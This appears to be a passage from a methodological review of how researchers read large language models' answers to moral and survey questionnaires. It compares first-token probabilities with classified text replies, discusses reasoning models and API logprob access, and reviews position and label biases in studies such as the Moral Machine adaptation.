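| Low | select one of the listed options |
| Medium | select one and give only a single letter |
| High | select one and start the answer with a single letter |
| Example | select one, following a dummy question that ends in "Answer: C" |

The first reading was the option letter with the highest probability at the first token. The options included "Refused", so a model could decline by choosing its letter. The second reading was the option that a classifier assigned to the model's written reply, which was generated with greedy decoding.

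The classifier was a Mistral model trained on hand-labelled replies. One person labelled 2,070 replies and a second checked them. The classifier matched the labels on 99% of the replies held back for testing. A simple search for a letter followed by a full stop matched them on 55%, and on only 25% of replies from the smallest Llama model. The errors from that search would have hidden the difference between the two readings. The classifier's error rate of about 1% is small compared with even the lowest mismatch rates in the study.

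Among the Llama 2 models, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. The Mistral models generally had lower rates. Moving from the low to the high instruction level reduced the mismatch for every model except one version of Mistral 7B. All six models date from 2023, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often the two readings would differ in a current model, though the reasons for the mismatch remain more relevant.

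### Where the mismatches came from

If the most likely first token is an option letter, greedy decoding prints it and the first-token method picks it, so the two readings nearly always agree. When they disagree, the reply usually began with something other than an option letter.

Some replies opened with a pleasantry. When asked how American universities compare with those of other developed nations, one model began with "Sure!" and reached "C. Above average" a dozen words later. Suppose that the probabilities for the first token were 0.90 for "Sure", 0.04 for A and 0.03 for C. The classifier would record C, but the first-token method would record A because it compares only the answer letters. A and C together have 7% of the probability, which belongs to replies that the model did not give.

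Refusals were the other large source of mismatches. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the time, either by choosing the printed "Refused" option or by declining in words. The 70B model refused less than 10% of the time. A refusal in words often starts with "I", so the ranking of the answer letters does not reveal it. But even if every refusal by the 7B model had caused a mismatch, refusals would account for only 51.4 points of its 66.2% mismatch rate, and the other 14.8 points would have come from questions it did not refuse.

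Wang and colleagues also ran the comparison on MMLU, the knowledge test. Its "moral scenarios" subject is the closest the study comes to a moral questionnaire. Llama 2 7B refused every question in that subject, but the first-token method still returned a letter for each. Someone who saw only those letters would have had no reason to suspect that the model had declined to answer.

The instruction with an example showed the model exactly what an answer should look like, yet it led to more mismatches than the high-constraint instruction in five of the six models. With Llama 2 70B, the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the high-constraint instruction. The researchers had shuffled the options, so a model that chose by content would have picked C at most about a third of the time. The written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

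The model was probably copying the dummy question's answer. The dummy question ended in "Answer: C" and the real question ended in "Answer:", so C was the obvious continuation. This raised the probability of C at the first token even when the model went on to write a sentence that chose another option. To check this, Wang and colleagues changed the dummy answer to "A/B/C". Both readings then shifted from C towards A and B, which means the example had influenced the written answers too. They advise against such examples for opinion questions, where no answer is correct and any example has to suggest one.

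### Which reading is more stable

When the two readings differ, researchers need a reason to trust one over the other. Opinion questions have no answer key, so Wang and colleagues compared the readings for consistency. They calculated the entropy of each model's answers over the ten option orders, which is 0 if the model gives the same answer every time. The written answers were more consistent in five of the six models. The exception was Mixtral, the largest of the Mistral models.

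| Model | Low: first token | Low: text | High: first token | High: text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.19 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Refusals probably explain part of the advantage. A model that refuses a question in all ten orders gets an entropy of 0 for it, which counts as perfect consistency. The gap between the two readings is widest in Llama 2 7B, which refused about half the time, and it nearly disappears in Llama 2 70B when the prompt asks for a letter first. Consistent refusals are useful information for a moral profile, but they don't show that the model has a stable moral view.

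A follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested consistency more thoroughly, though on MMLU instead of opinion questions. It covered four models and altered each question by misspelling words, swapping letters or words, reordering the options, or adding three more options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know"). The written answers' advantage in consistency grew as the two readings disagreed more often.

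| Model | Mismatch rate | Entropy after reordering: first token | Entropy after reordering: text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Adding the three extra options changed up to nearly 70% of first-token answers in the Llama and Gemma models, but far fewer of the written answers. In Mistral, about a quarter of both first-token and written answers changed. Where the two kinds of answer disagreed more than 50% of the time, the written answers also depended less on option position than first-token answers that had been statistically corrected for position bias.

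*Look at the Text* also tried reading a later token, the second for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma, because the Llama 2 models always began a reply with a blank token and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". The token answers became slightly more stable but were still less stable than the text answers, so reading the wrong position was only part of the problem.

The study recommends looking at the text whenever the mismatch rate is unknown. That is sensible, although the evidence linking mismatch to stability comes from only four models. Refusals are a problem here too, since Llama 2 7B showed no position bias on the 895 moral scenarios because it refused every one.

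### Eight methods against human answers

Unlike both of these studies, Ahnert and colleagues' comparison of eight methods, described above, has real answers to check against. They used newer open-weight models: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 32 billion, and Qwen 3 with 8 and 32 billion. They ran both Qwen models with and without reasoning. The three vote surveys covered the American election of 2016 and the German elections of 2017 and 2025. In the Likert survey, from 2021, Americans answered seven questions on a five-point scale.

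Ahnert and colleagues scored predictions for individuals by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every answer option equal weight, so a model can't do well by always predicting the most popular party. For groups, such as women or the residents of one state, they measured the distance between the predicted and real answer distributions. On the vote questions this was the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. They then used a regression to estimate how much each method changed these measures compared with plain first-token probabilities. The table gives the estimates for one vote survey and for the survey with the Likert scale. Asterisks mark effects that are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

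| Method | Individuals, German vote 2017 (higher is better) | Individuals, Likert 2021 (higher is better) | Groups, German vote 2017 (lower is better) | Groups, Likert 2021 (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-token restricted | +0.051* | −0.032* | +0.044 | +0.008 |
| Answer prefix | +0.069* | −0.021* | −0.120* | +0.002 |
| Restricted choice | +0.242* | +0.015 | −0.165* | +0.012* |
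| Restricted reasoning | +0.219* | +0.052* | −0.197* | −0.010* |
| Verbalized distribution | +0.233* | +0.011 | −0.219* | −0.016* |
| Open-ended classification | +0.215* | +0.037* | −0.174* | −0.001 |
| Open-ended distribution | +0.212* | +0.018* | −0.216* | −0.006 |

Restricted choice was the best method for individuals on all three vote surveys. The verbalized distribution was best for groups on three of the four surveys, though its lead over first-token probabilities in the American vote survey was too small to be reliable. In the 2017 German survey, the verbalized distribution brought the predicted distribution about 22 percentage points closer to the real one.

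Part of the gain for individuals comes from fewer invalid responses, because Ahnert and colleagues counted these as wrong and the token-probability methods produced more of them. This can't be the full explanation, because the group comparison excluded every set-up with more than 10% invalid responses, and plain first-token probabilities still did much worse on both German surveys.

Moral questionnaires look more like the Likert survey, where the differences were much smaller and restricted reasoning did best for individuals. Built-in reasoning also helped there. Switching it on raised the estimated effect of Qwen 3 32B from 0.055 to 0.091, but lowered it on all three vote surveys. One Likert survey with seven questions is limited evidence, but it gives some reason to test methods that let the model write before it chooses.

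Matching human answers is a different goal from describing the model itself. If the prompt describes a conservative Republican from Texas, the correct answer is whatever that person told the interviewer, and a method is good if it recovers that answer. The method that best predicts Texans' answers might work because it draws on what the model has learned about Texans, so it may not be the best way to find out what the model would tell a user about loyalty or harm. The results of Ahnert and colleagues are good evidence that the choice of method matters in newer models, but much weaker evidence about which method to use for a model's moral profile.

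A study of the model's own answers needs a different standard, and the natural one is the text the model writes to users. By that standard, a first-token reading is valid only if it predicts that text.

### The case for probabilities

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue for reading probabilities. A model computes next-token probabilities whenever it runs, so a researcher can read them directly. Asking the model a question instead tests both whether it has learned some regularity and whether it can report it, so a wrong answer might only mean that it failed to report what it had learned. Reading probabilities is also deterministic in principle, since the same parameters and text give the same probabilities, and it covers the whole distribution, including answers that a small sample would miss.

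Their experiments support this for language. To test grammar, they compared the probability a model gave to "Every child has studied" with the probability it gave to "Every child have studied". They also asked the model whether each sentence was good English, and which of the two was better. They ran similar comparisons on predicting the last word of a sentence and on judging plausibility, for example whether an archer released an arrow or an interview. Across six models, reading the probabilities directly nearly always did best. The direct results agreed less with the prompted answers as the question became less like next-word prediction.

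Hu and Levy's comparison doesn't support reading the first token of a questionnaire answer, because they took the prompted answers from probabilities too, by comparing "Yes" with "No" or "1" with "2". Their two methods differ in whether the prompt contains a question about the sentence or only the sentence. An item that asks a model to rate its agreement from 1 to 6 is a prompted question, and prompting did worse.

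Applied to moral questions, Hu and Levy's direct method would compare the probabilities of "It is wrong to break a promise" and "It is fine to break a promise". This measures which sentence is more likely as text. A model may well assign a sentence a high probability because people often write it, so the comparison probably does not capture what the model would endorse. Hu and Levy allow for prompting when a question is hard to translate into a direct measurement, as most moral questionnaire items seem to be.

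Hu and Levy's six models included several instruction-tuned models, but no chat models. Kauf (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested base and instruction-tuned models and found that, in both, sentence probabilities measured plausibility more reliably than the models' prompted judgements did. Instruction tuning usually left the probabilities as informative as before, but sometimes made them less so. Hu and Levy's argument therefore seems to hold for instruction-tuned models in its original field, where the researcher scores a sentence without asking the model a question.

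The evidence on first-token readings is more mixed. Cappelletti and colleagues found that reading first-token probabilities after a fixed answer prefix was often as accurate as letting the model write freely and classifying the result. These probabilities can therefore indicate the model's answer when read at the right position. But the test questions had correct answers, and the models usually answered them. In Ahnert and colleagues' experiment, the prefix did little to make newer models' answers agree across option formats.

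In practice, a probability distribution over answers can also contain little more information than the single answer the model would print. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and found that, for most models, they were close to either 0 or 1. The study discarded first tokens that represented neither answer, such as the "As" that begins "As an AI model I cannot", so a near-certain "yes" might apply only to the replies in which a model agreed to answer.

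First-token probabilities can still spare a researcher many repeated queries if they match what the model writes. The researcher can check this with little effort by having the model write out its replies to a few dozen items and comparing them with the first-token answers before relying on the probabilities for the rest.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the answer, so the first token of their output is no longer tied to the score. In the format that *AdaptThink* (2025) describes, the model explores and checks its work at length, writes a marker that ends the thinking, and then gives the final solution. On a moral item, the first token might be "Okay" or "The", and the probability of the digit 4 at that point provides almost no information about the rating the model will give.

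Ahnert and colleagues' solution, reading the first token after the reasoning, captures only one chain of thought. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) shows how that reading relates to the model's overall probability of an answer. If $x$ is the question, $z$ a chain of thought and $y$ an answer, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z).$$

The probability of an answer is its average probability over all the chains of thought the model might write, weighted by how likely each one is. Reading the answer token's probability once gives $P(y \mid x, z)$, the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ after a single chain of thought $z$.

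Suppose that 60% of a model's chains of thought on an item favour a rating of 2 and 40% favour a 5, and that after each chain the model puts 98% probability on the favoured digit and 2% on the other. The expected score across chains is about 3.2. A researcher who reads the probabilities after a single chain gets an expected score of either 2.06 or 4.94, and the model looks almost certain in both cases because those probabilities don't include the variation between chains.

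Two studies suggest that real models behave somewhat like this. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models were systematically more confident in the tokens of their final answers than in their thinking tokens. It describes the answer phase as stating a conclusion the model has already formed. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning made the output distribution more concentrated when tasks had fixed answer options. Its tasks included algebra and coin-flip problems, which have right answers, so the effect could be weaker on moral items.

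The remedy is to sample many chains of thought and average the results. But if nearly all the probability falls on one digit each time, averaging the probabilities gives almost the same result as counting the printed digits, so reading the probabilities saves almost nothing over sampling the answers.

Researchers can also switch the reasoning off, where the model allows it, and read the first token as before. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* points out that the probability of an answer without thinking is a different quantity from the average in the formula. A moral score obtained this way describes the model with reasoning off and may not hold when people use the model with reasoning on.

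### Which hosted models still show their probabilities

Many of the best-known models run only on their developers' servers, and the developers decide what researchers can see. Hu and Levy noted that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before their paper was accepted. Access has generally become harder since then.

Whether OpenAI returns token probabilities depends on the model and its settings. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* notes that support for parameters varies, particularly for newer reasoning models. The developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* records an error message rejecting requests for token probabilities from reasoning models, although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI accepts the request only if the user sets the reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI's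 guide to GPT-5.6 still lists that setting. According to its guide to GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. If the same rule applies to the GPT-6 family, nobody outside the company can take a first-token reading from its flagship model.

Anthropic offers an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's models run on Claude, but it ignores requests for token probabilities, according to the company's documentation from September 2025. A user reported in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected such requests. That model is several generations old, so researchers would have to test whether a current Gemini model accepts them. With open-weight models, researchers who run the model on their own machines can read every probability it computes.

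Even when a company returns probabilities, its list may leave out an answer option. If the list holds the $n$ most likely tokens, a missing option can have a probability of at most $1/(n+1)$, because at least $n$ other tokens are as likely or more so. This limit is about 5% for a list of 20 and 25% for a list of 3. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which uses lists of 20, divides the probability left outside the list equally among the missing options, but gives none of them more than the least likely option on the list. This estimate is reasonable, and with 20 tokens its error is small as long as the listed options hold most of the probability.

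Uneven access matters most when a study compares models from different companies. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) had 21 models rate short descriptions of moral violations from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4. For the non-reasoning OpenAI models and the xAI models, it multiplied the three most likely ratings by their probabilities and added the results. For all the others, including Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, it averaged ten separate replies. The formula for the first group does not divide by the total probability of the three tokens, so any remaining probability counts as a rating of 0. If a model gave the ratings 4, 3, 2 and 1 probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the formula would return 2.9, while repeated sampling at temperature 1 would average 3.0. The bias is small here, but it grows with the probability outside the three tokens, and it always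 makes the models in the first group look more lenient than sampling would.

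## Experiments that reorder or relabel the options

Even with the extraction method fixed, a model's answer can change with the order or labels of the options. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and label bias is a tendency to choose it because of its label, such as A or 1. Swapping two options isn't enough to separate these biases, because the option that moves to the top usually also gets the label A.

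### Separating position from label

If an item asks whether breaking a promise is "acceptable" or "wrong", switching from "A. Acceptable, B. Wrong" to "A. Wrong, B. Acceptable" changes both the position and the label of "wrong". Separating the two effects requires two more layouts, in which B comes before A.

A simple model treats each pull as an addition to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of answering "wrong":

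$$\log \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{acceptable})} = \theta + s\,\pi + t\,\lambda$$

Here $\theta$ is the preference that remains without any layout effect, $\pi$ is the pull of the first position, and $\lambda$ is the pull of the label A. The sign $s$ is $+1$ if "wrong" comes first and $-1$ if it comes second. The sign $t$ is $+1$ if "wrong" has the label A and $-1$ if it has B. With $\theta = 0.5$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1.5$, the four layouts give these results:

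| Layout | Log-odds of "wrong" | Probability of "wrong" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Wrong, B. Acceptable | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| B. Acceptable, A. Wrong | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| B. Wrong, A. Acceptable | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| A. Acceptable, B. Wrong | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The log-odds of "wrong" average 2.0 when it has the label A and −1.0 when it has B, and half the difference is the label pull, 1.5. They average 1.0 when "wrong" comes first and 0 when it comes second, and half that difference is the position pull, 0.5. The average over all four layouts is 0.5, which is the underlying preference. A researcher who used only the two alphabetical layouts would see probabilities of 0.92 and 0.18 for "wrong", and could work out that the two pulls add up to 2 but not the size of each.

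Numbered scales raise the same problem. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reverses the scale on a question about the importance of religion, so that 1 means "very important" in one version and "not at all important" in the other. This changes both the position and the number of every answer, whereas printing the original scale from 4 down to 1 would change only the positions.

### A census questionnaire and the letter A

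In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions cover facts such as a person's sex, health insurance and income. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. For each question, the researchers read the first-token probabilities of the option letters and renormalised them.

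When the options were in the Census Bureau's order, a base model's answers were about equally spread out whatever the question. For example, the models' answers had similar entropy when the question was about sex, on which Americans divide almost evenly, and when it was about giving birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer no. This suggested that the layout affected the models' answers more than the content did.

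To test whether models favor particular letters regardless of content, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rearranged the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They tried every possible order for questions with up to six answers, but at most 50 orders for OpenAI's models because of the cost. A model that responded only to content would give each letter the same average probability, $1/k$ for a question with $k$ options. Every model's average probability for the letter A differed substantially from this value. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning didn't noticeably reduce it. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex changed GPT-2's responses from mostly male to mostly female.

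Another experiment, on five families of mostly base models, randomised positions and letters independently. Position bias and label bias were both statistically significant on most questions. Label bias was more widespread, and position bias shrank more as models grew. The researchers suspected that models assign A more probability because so many English sentences begin with it. When they replaced B with I, an even more common opening word, the small models favoured I. They then tried letters with similar frequencies, such as R, S and N. Label bias became somewhat less common, but position bias increased considerably, so neutral labels do not solve the problem.

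Once the researchers averaged each model's answers over the different orders, the base models' answers were almost uniform on every question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were not much closer to those of the American population. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only six of the 25 questions.

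In studies that compare a model's answers with those of social groups, a model whose answers are spread almost evenly across the options will appear to resemble whichever group has the most evenly divided answers, whatever its training data contained. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in all three sets of surveys they examined.

A census question is an odd test of a model because the prompt doesn't indicate the sex of "this person", so an even split is a sensible reply. A statement about cruelty gives a model much more to respond to. But the researchers found similar results when they repeated the test, without OpenAI's models, on about 1,500 American opinion questions and 2,300 from international surveys, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

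### Whether the biases resemble human ones

People also tend to favour options near the top of a list in written surveys. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models react as people do to changes in option order and to four other changes in question form. They put Pew opinion questions to nine models and sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1.

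One test reversed the order of the options in 271 questions. Another used 40 pairs of questions, in which one question asks about allowing something and the other about forbidding it. People are typically more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. A control test added misspellings that don't usually change people's answers.

The table gives the average shift in each test, apparently in percentage points. Positive numbers in the first two columns mean a shift in the same direction as humans. The last column gives the shift caused by adding random typos to the questions from the order test. Asterisks mark statistically significant shifts.

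| Model | Reversed options | "Forbid" instead of "allow" | Typos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | +24.9* | −60.4* | +1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | +45.8* | −55.1* | +11.6* |
| Llama 2 70B | +5.1* | −42.2* | −1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −9.8* | −7.1 | +7.2* |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | −9.3* | −7.3 | +7.7* |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | −0.5 | +4.0 | +0.2 |
| Solar (tuned Llama 2 70B) | −9.7* | +6.8 | +2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 | +25.3* | +5.0 |
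| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | −11.1* | +8.6 | +3.9 |

When the options were reversed, the three base models shifted in the same direction as humans, while most of the tuned models shifted the other way. The first option was always labeled A, so a preference for that letter would produce the same shift as the one seen in the base models.

Label bias could also explain the large allow/forbid effects in the base models. "Yes" was option A and "No" was option B in both versions. The score subtracts the share of "yes" answers to the "forbid" question from the share of "no" answers to the "allow" question, so a model that always chose A would get −100. A bias toward the word "yes" would have the same effect. Some of the paired questions also differ in more than the verb. In one printed example, the first question is about advertisers using facial recognition and the second is about employers using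 it.

The typo results make it harder to call any of these shifts human-like. In Llama 2 7B Chat, random typos moved the answers almost as much as reversing the options did, and one way of scrambling letters moved them more, by 12.7 points. Misspellings had a larger effect on the chat version than on its base model in 23 of the 29 comparisons where both effects were significant. A change after reversal may therefore partly reflect a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

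More recent work finds a fairly consistent preference for the end of the list. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models World Values Survey questions, applying ten kinds of change to the wording or the options across more than 167,000 simulated interviews. According to Kreutner and colleagues' summary, all nine models favoured an answer more when it came last than when it came first. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same answer over 20 times as often when it came last. That ratio could mean a rise from 1% to 20% or from 4% to 80%, so it doesn't show how far an average score would move.

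Larger models such as Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more robust but still affected. Reversing the options, adding typos and paraphrasing the question affected the answers more than swapping letters within a word or removing the option to refuse.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) measured how far the effect moves answers along the response scale. It reversed the scale for half the samples, converted those answers back to the original order, and rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1. The averages under the two orders differed by about 0.20, again in the direction of later options. The same difference on the MFQ-30 would be one point per item, or six points on a summed foundation score, which is nearly as large as the gap between care and purity among the American moderates mentioned earlier.

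### The Moral Machine and its case labels

In the Moral Machine experiment, people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto adapted it for language models in 2024. Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked the model to name the better one. The outcomes differed in features such as the age, sex or number of the people who would die. From many such choices, Takemoto estimated how much each feature affected a group's chance of being spared, and published the estimates as the models' moral preferences.

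Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated this on Llama 2 7B Chat with 50,000 scenarios. The model gave a valid answer in 79.8% of them, and 53% of the time it chose Case 1. The resulting preferences were virtually identical to Takemoto's. The model appeared to favour saving more people over fewer, the old over the young, men over women, and people of high status over people of low status.

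Oh and Demberg then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", leaving the scenarios unchanged. The model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

If the scenarios are balanced, each kind of person appears equally often under each label, so a model that always answers (B) should show no moral preferences. The strong preferences under (A) and (B) led Oh and Demberg to check how Takemoto's program had generated the scenarios, and they found large imbalances in almost every feature.

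| Feature associated with Case 1 | Original scenarios | Rebalanced scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pets / humans | 6,278 / 2,039 | 4,115 / 4,176 |
| Old / young | 6,385 / 2,071 | 4,176 / 4,186 |
| Male / female | 6,249 / 2,126 | 4,152 / 4,060 |
| Passengers / pedestrians | 0 / 24,831 | 12,540 / 12,552 |

In the first row, for example, a model that always picked Case 1 would side with the pets in 75% of the original scenarios, and one that always picked Case 2 would do so in 25%. A researcher would report that the two models had strong, opposite views about animals, even though both had ignored the scenarios. In the rebalanced data, both figures would be very close to 50%.

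This explains the reversal under (A) and (B) well, but it is a weaker explanation of the profile that Takemoto first reported. A model that chose Case 1 53% of the time regardless of content would favor the pets in about 51.5% of the original scenarios. Any preference much larger than that must have come from something else, such as a label bias that varied with scenario type.

Oh and Demberg next ran the rebalanced scenarios on eight models. Two versions of OLMo chose Case 2 at least 95% of the time, and most of their preferences were close to zero. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo split their answers fairly evenly between the two cases. GPT-4 chose Case 2 in 59% of scenarios and Case 1 in 33%, which has to be an effect of the layout, since the content was balanced. These larger models did show preferences on several features, but these often differed from those in Takemoto's study.

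The researchers also tested how often small changes to the prompt altered a model's choice between the same two outcomes. One test swapped the labels and left the outcomes in place, so that Case 2 came first. Another swapped the outcomes and kept Case 1 first. They also varied the punctuation and instructions, giving 16 versions in all.

| Model | Labels exchanged | Outcomes exchanged | "Case 1/2" changed to "(A)/(B)" | Same choice in all 16 versions |
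| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 10.0% | 78.2% | 38.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 36.7% | 19.3% | 19.8% | 12.6% |

Mistral's results fit a preference for a position better than the preference for a label that Oh and Demberg propose. Each of the first two tests moves the label "Case 1" to the other outcome, so a model that always chose that label would switch outcomes in both. A model that always chose the outcome in a particular position would switch only when the outcomes changed positions, which is close to what Mistral did.

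Some of the changes in the table are probably sampling noise. The models answered at temperature 0.6, and a model with an 80% chance of choosing one of two outcomes will give different answers in 32% of pairs of identical runs. Requiring the same choice in 16 versions is also a strict test for a model with weak preferences.

The 70B model was much steadier on some questions than others. For each feature, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 scenarios whose two options differed only in that feature, then compared the model's choices under the original prompt and two variants. On average, the three choices were not all the same in 16% of scenarios about humans and pets, 22% of those about saving more or fewer people, and 70% of those about men and women. Three random choices between two options would not all match 75% of the time, so the model's choices about gender were close to random.

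Oh and Demberg conclude that the models they tested are not capable of complex moral reasoning. The evidence for the 70B model seems to support a narrower claim, that it has a few clear preferences. Indifference between saving a man and saving a woman is a defensible moral position, but the prompt didn't offer it as an answer, so an indifferent model's choice had to depend on something else. In the additive model above, a pull reverses a choice only when it is stronger than the opposing preference. That would account for the 70B model's unstable answers about gender and stable ones about pets.

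Tjuatja and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. In seven of their nine models, they found no general link between uncertainty and sensitivity to changes in question form. But those models were older, and most were smaller.

As a control, Oh and Demberg replaced the dilemmas with a choice between killing people and sparing them. Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare them 99% of the time on average with the case labels and 94% with letters, so it could follow the format. Its rate was lower, at 79%, when (B) came before (A), and Llama 3 8B's fell from 97% to 48%. Oh and Demberg suspect that this order is unfamiliar from training. If so, the layouts needed to separate position from label have an effect of their own, and adding the effects of position and label gives only an approximation. Labels without a natural order might avoid this problem.

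### Order in choices between moral violations

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on simpler choices in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. In each prompt, they presented two one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour as Situation 1 and Situation 2 and asked which was morally worse. The descriptions covered seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The principles form 21 pairs, and the researchers used six sets of descriptions with different levels of severity, which gave 126 pairs of descriptions.

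GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick each received every pair in both orders, with reasoning off. The researchers read the first-token probabilities of "1" and "2". These two tokens held at least 98% of the probability on average in every model, so renormalising over them discarded little probability.

The main question was whether a model's 21 choices in a set were transitive, meaning that if it judged X worse than Y and Y worse than Z, it also judged X worse than Z. Without transitivity, no ranking of the seven violations can describe all the choices. Five models, six severity levels and two orders gave 60 sets. In 36 of them, a single ranking matched the model's more probable choice in every pair. Only eight still passed when the model had to put at least 90% of its probability on the choice the ranking implied.

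Reversing the pairs changed the ranking, or the places where transitivity failed, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, giving the same result at three of the six levels. DeepSeek did so at one level, and the other three models at none.

In Grok's fourth set, with the pairs in their original order, the act ranked worst of seven was a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel, and the mildest was a coach's wife sponsoring a bake sale for her husband's rival team. When the order within each pair was reversed, the squirrel act fell to sixth, the bake sale rose to third worst, and a man quickly canceling a blind date on seeing the woman ranked worst. If position alone decided every pair, the reversal would turn the whole ranking upside down, and the actual change was fairly close to that.

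The experiment can't separate position from label, because Situation 1 always came first. Transitivity also doesn't rule out a layout effect. A model that always picked the first situation would produce a perfect ranking if the researcher printed the seven descriptions in a consistent order.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six severity levels. This gave four of the five models a transitive ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the mildest, much as most people rank them. The researchers call this an artefact of averaging because, they say, the combined rankings match none of the separate ones. In their results, however, GPT-5.2's combined ranking is the same as the one it gave in both orders at the fourth severity level.

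The average might also contain real information. Four models produced almost the same ranking, which would be surprising if it came only from noise. Human raters also judged the physical harms more severe than the acts of disloyalty at every level, so averaging may have revealed a modest response to severity that a large order effect had hidden. Because Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and descriptions together, their results don't show the effect of averaging over orders alone.

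### Averaging over orders

Averaging across option orders is the usual remedy for order effects, and it protects a study from the kind of error that Oh and Demberg found. But the average of two probabilities generally differs from the preference the model would show if neither position nor label affected its answer.

In the promise example, with a true log-odds of 0.5 and a total layout pull of 2, the true probability of "wrong" is 0.62. The two alphabetical orders give log-odds of 2.5 and −1.5, or probabilities of 0.92 and 0.18, which average 0.55. This average still favors "wrong" but understates the preference. With a pull of 5, the average would be 0.50, and the preference would almost disappear.

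For the census results, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged probabilities, and the small models had the strongest bias toward A. A strong bias would produce their nearly uniform averages whether or not the models also had some preference about the content. The larger models had a weaker bias, so their averages are better evidence of a lack of preference.

Averaging the log-odds solves the problem in this example, since 2.5 and −1.5 average to 0.5. This works only if the pull is equally strong in both orders. Suppose it adds 2 when "wrong" comes first but subtracts only 1 when "wrong" comes second. The log-odds are then 2.5 and −0.5, and their average of 1.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.73, when the true value is 0.62. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.65, which is closer. We can't tell from two orders alone which case applies, because different combinations of preference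 and pull give the same two numbers.

Log-odds are defined only for probabilities above 0 and below 1, but a model that gives the same answer in all ten sampled replies has an estimated probability of exactly 0 or 1. Researchers who can only sample text will therefore often have to use the ordinary average.

For some purposes, the average of the two probabilities is still the right number. If users see the two orders equally often, a model that answers "wrong" with probability 0.92 in one order and 0.18 in the other will answer "wrong" 55% of the time. The log-odds average instead estimates how the model would answer if the layout had no effect, which no user observes.

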